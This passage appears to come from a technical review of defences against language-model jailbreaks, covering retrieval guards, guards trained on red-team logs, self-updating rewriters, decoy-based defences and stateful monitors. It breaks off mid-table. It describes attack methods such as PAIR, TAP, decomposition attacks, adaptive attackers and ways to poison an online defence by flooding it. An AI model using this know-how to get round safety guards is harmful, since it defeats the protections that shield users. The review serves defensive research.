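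Peng and colleagues measured false refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. All five methods increased the refusal rate by what the researchers consider an acceptable amount, and fine-tuning increased it least. They show this result in a graph without exact figures. The test favours the fine-tuned guard, because its training included harmless prompts from WildChat and the researchers adjusted the guard to keep its previous refusal rate. Filters had also removed inappropriate content from the dataset, so it probably contains few of the borderline requests that a guard is most likely to block by mistake.

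### KG-DF

SCR and Rapid Response both need at least one example of an attack before they can adapt to it. In *KG-DF*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement by storing a knowledge graph of facts about subjects instead of past attacks. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences about 16 sensitive areas, such as fraud and animal abuse, and 15 general ones, such as medicine and the arts. GPT-3.5 then reduced the sentences to triples, such as (basil, goes with, tomato), each giving two nodes of the graph and the edge that joins them.

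When a prompt arrives, GPT-3.5 extracts its keywords, and KG-DF finds the closest triples and adds them to the prompt as a warning. The target model turns the warning into a sentence, checks whether the prompt conflicts with it, then answers or refuses.

This is a sensible idea, since a jailbreak can change nearly everything about a request except what the attacker wants. For example, a request for a pizza recipe is still about pizza when translated into Latin. However, KG-DF will retrieve the wrong facts if the disguise also prevents the model that extracts the keywords from identifying the subject.

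In the paper's own tests, GCG (the attack of Zou and colleagues), TAP and PAIR each succeeded on at most 6% of requests against KG-DF across five target models. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 6% on Vicuna and from 34% to 0% on GPT-4.

It is less clear that the knowledge graph helps lower the ASR. KG-DF compares the keywords with every triple and takes the closest matches without following any edges, so a plain list of triples would give the same results. The stored facts may not matter much either. In one comparison, adding the warning to the prompt left the ASR at 13%, while telling the target to judge the request before answering brought it down to 0%. In another, a crude method found keywords that were only 37% relevant to the original prompt, yet the ASR was still just 9%. A target that first considers whether a request is harmful might do nearly as well with no stored facts, but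 the tests don't include that version.

KG-DF took an average of 7.1 seconds per prompt in one test, compared with 2.5 seconds for a fixed safety reminder. Depending on the model, models using KG-DF wrongly refused 3% to 8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Liu and colleagues don't report rates for the undefended models, so we can't tell how many of these refusals KG-DF caused. The graph could in principle include features of new attacks, but they leave such updates to future work.

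### Turning red-team logs into tests and training data

Every automated attack produces a log of prompts that worked. Developers can use these logs for regression tests, which rerun old attacks after each change to check that the fixes still hold. For example, a developer who has fixed a weakness to harmful requests in Latin would keep those requests and try them on every later version of the model. Adding some harmless Latin questions would show whether the fix has blocked all requests in Latin.

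Peng and colleagues' benchmark is close to a public version of this. It covers six kinds of attack, an altered version of each, and harmless prompts, and it uses different harmful requests for training and testing. The altered versions matter because a regression test made only of old prompts would miss a case like Yu and colleagues' ChatGPT template, which worked again once they modified it.

Logs can also provide training data for guards. Schwartz and colleagues generated 1,087 harmless and 1,084 harmful prompts from content policies, and used GAP to turn 1,079 of the harmful ones into jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned Prompt Guard, a small classifier, on the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts.

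Before fine-tuning, the guard detected 16% of the jailbreaks that GAP wrote for AdvBench requests. After fine-tuning on GAP's prompts it detected 70%, compared with 52% for a guard trained on TAP's prompts. On TAP's own jailbreaks, the guard trained on GAP's prompts detected 66% and the one trained on TAP's prompts detected 60%. An attack that carries knowledge forward may therefore produce better training data, but GAP also used a larger attacker model than TAP normally does, which could explain the difference.

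The effect on harmless prompts is harder to interpret:

| Test set | Harmful prompts detected, before → after | Harmless prompts flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GAP's own data | 64.6% → 86.1% | 96.2% → 4.7% |
| ToxicChat | 14.0% → 88.4% | 95.0% → 6.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.2% → 59.4% | 43.6% → 56.1% |

On the first two test sets, the original guard flagged about 95% of harmless prompts, so almost any change would have been an improvement. On ToxicChat, reversing all its verdicts would have detected 86% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones, which is about as good as the fine-tuned guard. Either the original guard was badly unsuited to this test or it was set up incorrectly. Schwartz and colleagues report average improvements of 108.5% in detection and 183.6% in accuracy, but both are relative to this poor starting point.

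On the third test set, false alarms increased, and the fine-tuned guard flagged harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. The guard did well on ToxicChat, but harmful prompts are rare in that dataset, so about 80% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms, which could cause trouble in practice.

### Who notices a new attack

The main objection to these defences is that a store can't contain an attack until someone has noticed it. Peng and colleagues reply that developers can find attacks sooner by monitoring their services, encouraging people to report jailbreaks and paying for reports. This works best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to malicious attackers'. Peng and colleagues concede that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer could cause serious harm. It is more suitable when an attacker needs many answers over a long period,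 because the developer has time to fix the weakness.

Some newer guards look for attacks in live traffic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues that guards need to keep updating because fixed ones struggle with unfamiliar attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how researchers tried this with a guard that the company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, a monitoring system flagged threats that the guard had missed, and the researchers used six of them to train six successive versions. Three were new disguises, and three were subjects that the guard didn't yet cover. The monitoring can't show how many other attacks went unnoticed.

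A developer can also look for attacks elsewhere. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly searches for new papers on jailbreaks and adds the attacks it finds to its store. This can't help against attacks that nobody has published. In *DARWIN* (2026), the guard trains continuously on prompts from an automated attack that keeps evolving. The guard detected an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. That figure doesn't count false alarms, and the approach depends on the automated attack finding what real attackers will use.

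Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a defence that learns from its failures. Its memory starts empty. A language model judges whether each answer was harmful. If it was, the system writes a rule that describes the form of the attack but not its subject. The system applies up to two relevant rules to each later prompt and can refuse outright, refuse more gently or answer.

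In tests on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the system learned its rules from the first batch of 20 attacks, and almost every later attack of the same kind failed. The attacker still receives the answers from which the system learns, so some early attacks succeed, as with Rapid Response. The system also never writes a rule for a prompt it has classified as harmless, even if the answer turns out to be harmful, so it learns nothing from attacks that look entirely innocent.

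This memory also seems to add little benefit over a good defence without one. Hu and Hooi compared their system with AegisLLM, which keeps nothing from one request to the next. When a language model judged the answers, the average ASR on Qwen2.5 7B over four kinds of attack was 1.6% with the memory system and 2.0% with AegisLLM. The gap was much larger when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but they consider that measure less reliable. Their system needs about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 43% longer.

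It also refuses more harmless requests as its memory grows. On XSTest, false refusals rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had learned from all four kinds of attack, although Hu and Hooi claim in their abstract that false refusals don't increase. They attribute the rise to a classifier that mistakes phrases like "kill a process" for attacks. But the memory must be partly responsible, because such a mistake can cause a refusal only if the memory contains a rule to apply. XSTest may understate the problem because it tests harmless uses of alarming words, while these rules describe the form of a request. Harmless role-play or coding requests would be a harder test.

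Storing harmless prompts as well as attacks might reduce false refusals. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) record the target's internal activity as it reads prompts of both kinds. The defence classifies a new prompt as an attack if the activity it produces is closer to that of the most similar stored attacks than to that of the most similar harmless prompts. It then simulates an answer to check the verdict and adds the result to its store. A wrong verdict could therefore cause later errors, much as a judge's mistakes can in an attack with a memory. The system's accuracy is unclear because the paper's abstract gives 98% and its introduction gives 85%. The method requires access to the target's internal workings, so a company couldn't use it to protect a model that it reaches only through text.

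### Attacks that don't match the store

Even a large store of known attacks may contain nothing similar to a new one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SCR may struggle with very new attacks and sometimes retrieve the wrong examples. Peng and colleagues greatly reduced the success of altered attacks, which is the best evidence against this objection, but they chose the alterations in advance. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows that a defence is present and changes method in response, could keep altering an attack until it works.

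There is no clear evidence that SCR, Rapid Response or KG-DF has been tested against an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues tested SCR against PAIR and TAP, which respond to the target's answers, but they don't specify whether the attacks searched against the defended model or reused prompts that had worked without the defence. This is also unclear for KG-DF. Peng and colleagues write that attackers who know about Rapid Response may be able to exploit its weaknesses, and they leave this to future research.

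Two of the 2026 defences come closer. *GuardrailAgent* reports that its defence performed worse when an adaptive attacker added text to known jailbreaks. The paper's explanation is that the added text distorted the original jailbreak and weakened its match with the stored material, while the defence's decision process remained sound. But an adaptive attacker would look for exactly this weakness in a defence that depends on retrieval. Hu and Hooi claim that their system withstands an attack that combines several disguises to avoid triggering its rules, but they report no figures for it.

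The tests cover attackers with a memory even less well. The GAP-trained guard had to detect prompts from an attack with a memory, but GAP could not learn from the guard's decisions. *DARWIN* trains its guard against an attack that evolves, but the 95.0% detection rate comes from standard benchmarks.

MemoAttack's logs give a rough idea of what such a test might find. Suppose a defence completely blocked MemoAttack's most successful family of approaches but had no effect on the others, which succeeded in 13% of their uses. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, the attack would still succeed on about 94% of requests within 20 attempts. The true figure would probably be lower, because attempts at the same request tend to fail together. But MemoAttack already drops approaches that stop working, so a defence that blocks only its most successful ones may do little more than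 slow it down.

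## Defences that disrupt the feedback an attack learns from

Like every trial-and-error attack, MemoAttack relies on the target's responses to find out when an approach has stopped working and should be dropped. The defender controls those responses and can make them less useful. A defence can change faster than the attacker can learn about it, or give replies that reveal little or mislead the attacker's judge.

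### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that ordinary refusals help attackers, because each one shows them that the prompt needs to change. They examined 100 PAIR attacks that got past a filter on incoming prompts. Of these, 12 succeeded at the first step, 14 at the second, 10 at the third, 44 at the fourth and 20 at the fifth.

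The final total of 100% doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds, because the sample contains only successful attacks. The jump in new successes at the fourth step suggests that the later prompts were better. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the number of new successes would tend to fall at each step as fewer attacks remained. In PAIR's original tests, by contrast, most successes came on the first or second prompt, so feedback may matter more when a filter blocks the obvious attempts.

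If every failure produced the same refusal, the attacker would learn much less. PAIR couldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless prompt, TAP would have no basis for choosing which branches to keep, and AutoDAN-Turbo couldn't easily use the response to look up strategies. But the attacker would still know which prompts had failed and could try something else. In the ten-approach example, the attack without a memory does only this, and it always succeeds within ten tries.

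### A defence that keeps learning

Kaneko and colleagues place a small language model, the rewriter, between the user and the target. It rewrites every prompt, and the target receives only the new version. The rewriter also keeps learning while the system is in use (online learning). The attacker still receives ordinary refusals, but the defence may have changed by the next attempt.

Training has three stages. In the first, the rewriter learns to turn a jailbreak prompt back into the plain harmful request behind it, which an aligned model will usually refuse. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless prompts. Let y be the target's response, a a reference answer and r a reference refusal, and let S measure the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. The reward for a harmless prompt is

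R = S(y, a) − max[(S(y, r) − S(a, r)) / (1 − S(a, r) + ε), 0],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first term rewards a response that resembles the reference answer. The second penalizes a response that resembles a refusal more than the reference answer does. For a harmful prompt, a and r swap places, so the rewriter earns a high reward when the target refuses.

Suppose someone asks how to bake bread, and the reference recipe and refusal have a similarity of 0.2. A response with similarities of 0.9 to the recipe and 0.2 to the refusal scores 0.9. A response identical to the refusal scores 0.2 − 0.8/0.8 = −0.8.

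The third stage takes place during use, when no reference answers are available. If the target's response contains any of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely. The reward is now

R = S(y, r) − α‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ stands for the rewriter's current parameters and θ₀ for their values before online learning began. The second term penalizes the rewriter for drifting far from its original state.

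### Damping repeated updates

An iterative attack sends many similar prompts, so updating on them would push the rewriter in the same direction repeatedly. The rewriter could then become very good at handling one narrow family of prompts and worse at everything else. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues shrink the part of each update that repeats earlier updates.

Each update follows a gradient g, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the parameters. The system keeps a running average v of past gradients and splits g into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it:

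g∥ = (g·v / |v|²) v

g⊥ = g − g∥

It then applies the damped update

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. For example, let g = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.01, the value used in the tests. Then g∥ = (3, 0) and g⊥ = (0, 4), so g′ = (0.03, 4). The repeated part almost disappears, while the new part is unchanged.

The system then updates the average to 0.8v + 0.2g, which turns it towards the latest gradient. If the same g arrives twice more, the length of the damped update falls from 4.0 to 2.0 and then to 1.1, compared with 5.0 each time without damping.

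The formula shrinks the parallel part of a gradient even when that part points the opposite way, so damping can also slow an update that would correct an earlier mistake. For example, a gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (−0.03, 4).

### Results of the online learning defence

Kaneko and colleagues tested three target models: GPT-4o mini, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. They call the first one GPT-4, though it is a smaller model. They used PAIR, TAP and three other attacks. AutoDAN, which is a different attack from AutoDAN-Turbo, evolves prompts by combining and altering them. LLMStinger trains its attacker model as it goes. I-GCG is a faster version of Zou and colleagues' attack and needs access to the target's weights, so they couldn't run it on GPT-4o mini.

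The attacks searched against the defended models, and the rewriter's earlier training excluded the attack being tested. Each table cell shows the result with no defence, then with the rewriter but no online updates, then with the updates. The percentages are the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as harmful. The last row gives perplexity on harmless questions, which measures how poorly the target's output matches a reference answer, so lower is better.

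| Test | GPT-4o mini | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 67 → 40 → 23% | 82 → 55 → 38% | 91 → 51 → 33% |
| PAIR | 69 → 43 → 30% | 88 → 58 → 32% | 98 → 61 → 31% |
| TAP | 62 → 41 → 24% | 78 → 50 → 35% | 91 → 45 → 32% |
| LLMStinger | 73 → 47 → 33% | 90 → 57 → 37% | 99 → 62 → 36% |
| I-GCG | – | 84 → 48 → 33% | 92 → 56 → 30% |
| Perplexity, harmless questions | 6.8 → 5.7 → 5.9 | 7.2 → 6.1 → 6.3 | 7.4 → 6.8 → 7.0 |

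Across the 14 combinations of attack and target, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 83% with no defence, 51% with the fixed rewriter and 32% with online updates. Most of the reduction therefore came from the fixed rewriter.

The five rival defences also alter prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding random changes. The best rival in each combination still left an ASR of 45% to 68%. Three other defences, which inspect the target's internal workings, came much closer to the online defence. On OLMo 2 and Llama 3, the online defence beat them by at most 4.1 points as measured by Llama Guard, and one of them did slightly better than it against AutoDAN. A defender with access to the target's internal workings can therefore reach similar attack success rates without online learning.

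It is unclear how much the updates disrupt an attack in progress. The rewriter learned throughout the evaluation set of about 2,000 harmful requests, so by the later requests it had seen the same attack many times. It updated once every five prompts, and PAIR made at most 20 attempts per request, enough for only about four small updates. Online learning also helped against two attacks that don't iterate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning the general form of an attack over many requests. Resetting the rewriter before each request would isolate what it learns during a single attack, but Kaneko and colleagues don't report doing this.

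Attacks would also make up a far smaller share of the requests to a real service, so the defence would have fewer chances to learn, at least until someone attacked it heavily.

The damping appears to matter. Removing it raised the ASR on Llama 3 by 10.9 points, which undid about half of the reduction from online learning. Replacing it with standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, worked less well.

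Perplexity on harmless questions improved significantly for two targets and didn't get worse for the third, while two rival defences, SmoothLLM and Prompt Restoration, raised it to between 9.2 and 10.5. Online updates reversed a little of the improvement on every target. The harmless test questions came from the same dataset as the rewriter's training questions, so the rewriter may partly have learned that dataset's style. Kaneko and colleagues don't report a false refusal rate, which is a more important measure than perplexity for a defence that trains itself to produce refusals. The defence added only a few milliseconds per prompt on average.

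Rewriting may not work against every kind of attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences, concludes that two of them, which rephrase or reconstruct prompts, can't remove an attack that lies in the prompt's meaning. The audit doesn't cover the defence of Kaneko and colleagues, which is meant to expose the harmful meaning instead of preserving the prompt. But that defence may have the same problem if its rewriter fails to detect the harmful meaning.

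### Learning only from refusals

The online defence learns nothing from a successful jailbreak, because it updates only when a response contains a refusal phrase, and a harmful answer contains none. The attacker can reuse the prompt, which will keep working unless updates from other prompts happen to block it. A partial answer also gives the attacker useful feedback without triggering an update. Rapid Response does learn from successful jailbreaks, by retraining a guard on them.

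A false refusal causes the opposite problem. If the target wrongly refuses a question about killing a computer process, the system treats the question as harmful and trains the rewriter to get more refusals for similar questions. The list of refusal phrases makes this more likely because it includes "That information is not available." A target could output this phrase when it has no information on a restaurant's opening hours, and the system would then learn from the question as if it were an attack.

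An attacker could exploit this rule by sending thousands of prompts about bread, each with something added to make the target refuse, until the rewriter began to cause refusals of ordinary questions about bread. Damping would limit the effect of near-identical prompts, but the attacker could vary the prompts so that the updates pointed in different directions.

Kaneko and colleagues include two safeguards that should limit such damage. The first is replay, in which the rewriter also trains on randomly chosen harmful and harmless prompts from its original data, using the original rewards. This keeps training it to get answers to harmless questions. The second is the penalty on drift. With α = 0.01, the value used in the tests, the penalty reaches 1, the highest possible score for a refusal, when the parameters are a distance of 10 from their starting values.

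These safeguards were designed to prevent forgetting, and their measured effects are small. Without replay, the attack success rate on Llama 3 rose by 1.1 points and perplexity by 0.3. Removing a regularization term, apparently the drift penalty, raised the success rate by 1.9 points and perplexity by 0.4. Kaneko and colleagues don't test what would happen if someone flooded the system. A developer could reduce that risk by checking refusals before learning from them, or by limiting how much any one account can influence the rewriter.

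### Vague replies and decoys

Other defences change what the attacker receives without changing the target's behaviour. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four cooperating agents built on language models. One delays suspicious requests and answers them vaguely. Another gives replies that seem helpful but contain nothing the attacker can use. A third analyses the conversation for signs of an attack, and the fourth coordinates the others. The replies become more deceptive as the evidence of an attack grows stronger.

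Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 harmful conversations of 3 to 10 turns. They report that it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 68.77% relative to other defences. Its advantage over the best rival, a defence that tells the target to put safety first, varied widely between targets. The published rates for each type of attack imply that 6 of the 100 conversations succeeded against GPT-4 with HoneyTrap and 8 with the rival. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 12 and 31.

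This comparison can't separate the benefit of deception from the benefit of detecting the attack, because a system that recognizes a harmful conversation could also stop the attack by refusing. The turns in the dataset's conversations also appear to be fixed, so deceptive replies can't change what the attacker says next. Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap also withstood a dedicated adaptive attacker and made attacks longer and more resource-intensive, which is closer to what the design is meant to achieve.

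*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which a separate "bait model" adds ambiguous replies and follow-up questions to the protected model's safe response. The questions are meant to reveal harmful intent before the user makes an explicit request.

### Harmless text that looks like success

ProAct, a defence by Zhao and colleagues, is designed to make the attacker believe that the jailbreak has already worked. When the target refuses a request, another model writes a harmless response that looks like a harmful answer, such as meaningless text presented as encoded instructions. A third model judges whether the response is convincing, and the system revises it until it passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts. An attack that stops at its first apparent success then ends without obtaining anything useful.

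The table shows the average ASR over four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini as the target. DAGR searches using deliberately varied prompts, and X-Teaming plans and adapts whole conversations:

| Attack | No defence | ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46.0% | 0.8% |
| TAP | 59.8% | 4.0% |
| DAGR | 87.3% | 35.3% |
| X-Teaming | 91.3% | 29.8% |

ProAct can respond only when the target or another safeguard has recognized the request as harmful. An ordinary filter must catch every harmful attempt, but ProAct may need only one detection because a false success can end the attack. When Zhao and colleagues combined ProAct with a filter on the target's outputs, X-Teaming succeeded on at most 2% of requests on each of the four benchmarks.

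ProAct's results look weaker on larger or independent tests. With GPT-OSS 20B as the target, ProAct cut X-Teaming's ASR from 89% to 11% on 100 requests from one benchmark, but only from 88.7% to 29.7% on the benchmark's full set of 3,817. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested ProAct on GPT-4o against five attacks that use long conversations. The average ASR fell from 58.3% to 42.4%, a much smaller drop than in most of ProAct's original tests.

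ProAct also depends heavily on the attacker stopping. On one benchmark, Zhao and colleagues attribute an average of 69% of successful defences to an attack ending early because its judge mistook harmless text for a successful jailbreak. An attacker could respond by collecting several apparent successes and reading them, or by checking whether the encoded text means anything. A person would probably notice the trick quickly, though checking every result would slow a large automated attack.

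### Rewriting responses to mislead the judge

D-Judge, a defence by Gong and colleagues, exploits the fact that judges are sensitive to style. It rewrites every response to keep the meaning but change the score the attacker's judge gives it, usually to a higher one. The attack may then stop too soon or build on a prompt that made no real progress.

Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter on pairs of responses that had the same meaning but that Llama Guard rated as differently harmful. The rewriter learned to produce the version rated more harmful. A separate model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other, and the system tries again if they don't.

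Because D-Judge manipulates judges, their scores on the rewritten text are unreliable. The reported ASR is therefore based on the target's original response at the point where the attack ended. On 159 HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, D-Judge reduced the average ASR of the five conversational attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of the ten existing defences tested reduced it to 40.4%. On AdvBench, PAIR's ASR fell from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%.

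Gong and colleagues also varied how the attacker used its judge. The table shows the results for X-Teaming, the attack that did best against D-Judge:

| Attacker's judge | No defence | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five-point scale | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| As above, but warned about rewriting | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| As above, no warning, and the attack continues after a top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o, four-point scale | 51.6% | 6.4% |
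| Gemini 3 Flash, four-point scale | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4, four-point scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |

D-Judge more than halved the attack success rate even when the attack continued after a top score, so it does more than make attacks stop early. But it was much less effective against the two newer judges. An attacker could also combine a newer judge with a longer search, or use another model to restore neutral wording in each response before judging it. The warning in the second row, a mild form of adaptation, made no difference.

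### False feedback and stored experience

False feedback could do more damage to an attack with a memory than to PAIR or TAP, because the attack would store its mistakes and reuse them on later requests. Suppose approach A works on 60% of requests and approach B never works. An accurate record makes the choice easy. Now suppose the defence replaces every refusal with a fake success that fools the attacker's judge 91% of the time, the average rate at which ProAct's responses fooled the judges it was tested on. The recorded success rates become

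A: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.91 = 96%

B: 0 + 1 × 0.91 = 91%.

The gap shrinks from 60 points to 5, and the attack will use B far more often than it should.

This prediction is untested, because neither ProAct nor D-Judge was tested against AutoDAN-Turbo, GAP or MemoAttack. An attacker could also avoid false feedback by building the memory on an undefended model. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to stop prompts prepared without feedback from the defended system. This is a serious limitation, because JailExpert's experience transferred well between models. False feedback is most useful when the attacker has to learn on the defended model itself.

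### The cost to honest users

ProAct did not change two models' scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but ProAct acts only after a refusal, and models have little reason to refuse IFEval's harmless instructions. The risk is greatest for people whose harmless requests the target wrongly refuses. They can respond to an ordinary refusal by rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere. With ProAct, they could instead receive nonsense presented as an answer to a harmful request they never made.

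HoneyTrap has a similar problem. An honest user whom it mistook for an attacker would get vague or misleading replies and might not realize it, so false alarms do more harm than they would with a defence that openly refuses. Li and colleagues report no effect on harmless queries, which they checked with a set of 100 harmless conversations they built.

D-Judge affects everyone because it rewrites every response. The average score on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to rate conversations out of 10, fell from 8.99 to 8.34, with larger losses in writing and the humanities. Gong and colleagues point out that D-Judge may have misled the MT-Bench judge too, and IFEval scores fell by no more than 0.01. The rewriter also learns to make answers sound more harmful, partly by removing warnings and cautious wording, so someone who asks about a medicine might get the same facts with less indication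 of the risks. This may be the most worrying effect, and neither test measures it. The check on meaning should catch some of these changes, but can't be relied on to catch subtle shifts in emphasis.

Rewriting also takes time. Gong and colleagues measured 5.4 milliseconds per word fragment and an average of 1.5 rewrites per ordinary response. A 500-fragment response would therefore take about four seconds longer. ProAct adds less overhead for ordinary users, because it processes only a few hundred extra fragments when the target doesn't refuse.

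Misleading responses could also interfere with legitimate red teaming. Outside researchers would see the same fake successes as attackers and might report jailbreaks that never happened. The developer would then have to keep the target's original responses long enough to check each report against them.

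## Defences that link requests over time

Records of past traffic can help detect jailbreak attempts as well as check red teamers' reports. Someone searching for a jailbreak sends a series of requests, and the series can reveal the attack even if no single request does. A service that judges PAIR's prompts one at a time, for example, treats twenty attempts by one attacker as twenty separate questions.

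A stateful defence assesses a request together with earlier requests. Kaneko and colleagues' online rewriter also changes in response to earlier prompts, but it doesn't identify which prompts belong together.

### Catching the search for an adversarial image

The idea comes from image classification. An *adversarial example* is an image with a small change that a person barely notices but that makes a classifier label it wrongly, such as calling a dog a cat. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier finds such an image by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different versions and watching how the label changes.

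Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the search for an adversarial image instead of recognizing the finished image. Their detector, Stateful Detection, saves each user's recent queries. When a new image arrives, it finds the k most similar images among them and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack.

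Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because a small rotation changes most of the pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to give similar images similar embeddings. They set the detector's threshold so that it would flag only 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

The service closes an account when it detects an attack. Chen and colleagues measure the burden on the attacker by the number of accounts needed, since each may require a phone number, a credit card or a fee. They recommend combining the detector with a defence against images prepared elsewhere, because it detects only attacks that search by querying the target.

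A year later, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the embedding with a fingerprint, made by applying a one-way hash function to many small pieces of the image and keeping some of the resulting codes. Nobody can easily reconstruct the image from these codes, but two nearly identical images share most of them. The system compares each new fingerprint with every stored one, whichever account it came from, and deletes its records every day or two.

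Li and colleagues tested five attacks that typically need thousands or tens of thousands of queries. Blacklight detected most of these attacks within their first two to six queries. For all but one attack, it flagged more than 90% of the queries, while Stateful Detection flagged fewer than 2%. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded against Blacklight, but 78% to 100% succeeded against Stateful Detection.

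Part of the difference arises because the older detector clears its history after each detection and must collect k more queries before it checks again. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that the detector can therefore flag at most one query in every k + 1. If k were 50, for example, that would be just under 2% of queries. This is enough if one detection ends the attack, but not if the attacker continues from another account.

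### The general rule and its trade-off

These detectors follow the same rule. In the notation of Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a function H turns a query into features, such as an embedding or a fingerprint. The defence flags a new query x if

distance(H(x), H(h)) ≤ τ for some earlier query h in the store,

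where τ is the threshold. Raising τ catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries that happen to be alike.

Hooda and colleagues derived limits on how well such a defence can do. In their simplest model, a query is a list of d numbers. H rounds each to the nearest whole number, and the defence flags a query that rounds to the same list as an earlier one. The attacker makes new queries by adding random noise with standard deviation β to each number. If F is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate D satisfies

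D ≤ 1 − (1 − F) · [2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)]ᵈ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With one number per query, the expression in square brackets is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. Noise that large changes the rounded value of a query that started at a whole number. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the defence can detect at most 95% of attack queries when β is 0.25, 68% when it is 0.5 and 38% when it is 1. With more numbers per query, the published limit is looser than it needs to be, because it uses the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in every position, although exceeding it in one position is enough to change the result.

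Accepting more false alarms raises the limit only slightly. At β = 0.5, increasing the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% raises the limit from 68.3% to 68.6%. The spread of the attacker's queries has a much larger effect on the limit.

Hooda and colleagues also derived a limit for other kinds of features. If δ is the attacker's noise, M is the average distance between two ordinary queries, and H stretches distances by a factor between L and U, their result is equivalent to

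D ≤ P( |δ| ≤ (U/L) · M/(1 − F) ).

The limit is higher when ordinary queries are far apart compared with the attacker's. But a high limit doesn't guarantee good detection, so tests are a better guide to how a real defence will perform. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar defence on two large collections of images. In every setting, detecting more attack queries meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attack queries became more spread out.

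### What changes with language

An adversarial image has to look like the original, so many of the attacker's queries closely resemble each other, whereas jailbreak attempts only need to share an aim. A request for a pizza recipe has hardly any words in common with its Latin translation, so a fingerprint of the exact text would not link the two. A defence for language models therefore has to compare the meaning or purpose of requests.

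A defence that links requests to a language model has fewer attempts to compare than one that protects an image classifier. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that a successful PAIR attack takes about twenty queries, compared with the thousands that image attacks usually need. Harmless requests are also often very similar. Thousands of people may ask how to bake bread on the same day, and anyone who gets an unhelpful answer may reword the question several times. In Hooda and colleagues' terms, ordinary queries are close together, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from them.

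An attacker can split a harmful task into several requests, none of which reveals the aim by itself. Suppose a model must never give out pizza recipes, and a user asks separately about kneading dough, making tomato sauce and setting the oven temperature. If the model answers all three questions, the user has a recipe. Researchers call this a *decomposition attack*. However, three cooks who weren't making pizza could have asked the same questions.

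Attacks with a memory may be easier to link in one respect, because they repeat what worked. MemoAttack relied heavily on one family of approaches, so its prompts may have a similar form even when their subjects differ. A monitor that recognizes this form could link them.

### Reading the whole conversation

Requests within a single conversation are the easiest to link because the service already groups them together. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far, the latest question and the model's draft answer. It then either delivers the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

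TurnGate tries to block the first answer that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. Stopping the conversation earlier might interrupt someone with a legitimate interest, and by any later point the user would already have the information. TurnGate considers the model's draft answer because the same question can be safe to answer in general terms but harmful to answer with the missing detail.

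To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity and marked the first answer in each that completed the harmful information. They added 8,000 harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary, so that the monitor couldn't rely on alarming words. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the marked examples and then used reinforcement learning to penalize blocks that came too early or too late.

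The table shows how several monitors performed on conversations held back from training. A harmful conversation counts as missed if the monitor hasn't blocked it by the time the user has enough information.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations not interrupted | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's questions | 64.8% | 41.2% |
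| Qwen3-4B, trained with one label per conversation | 60.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on each turn, before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% |
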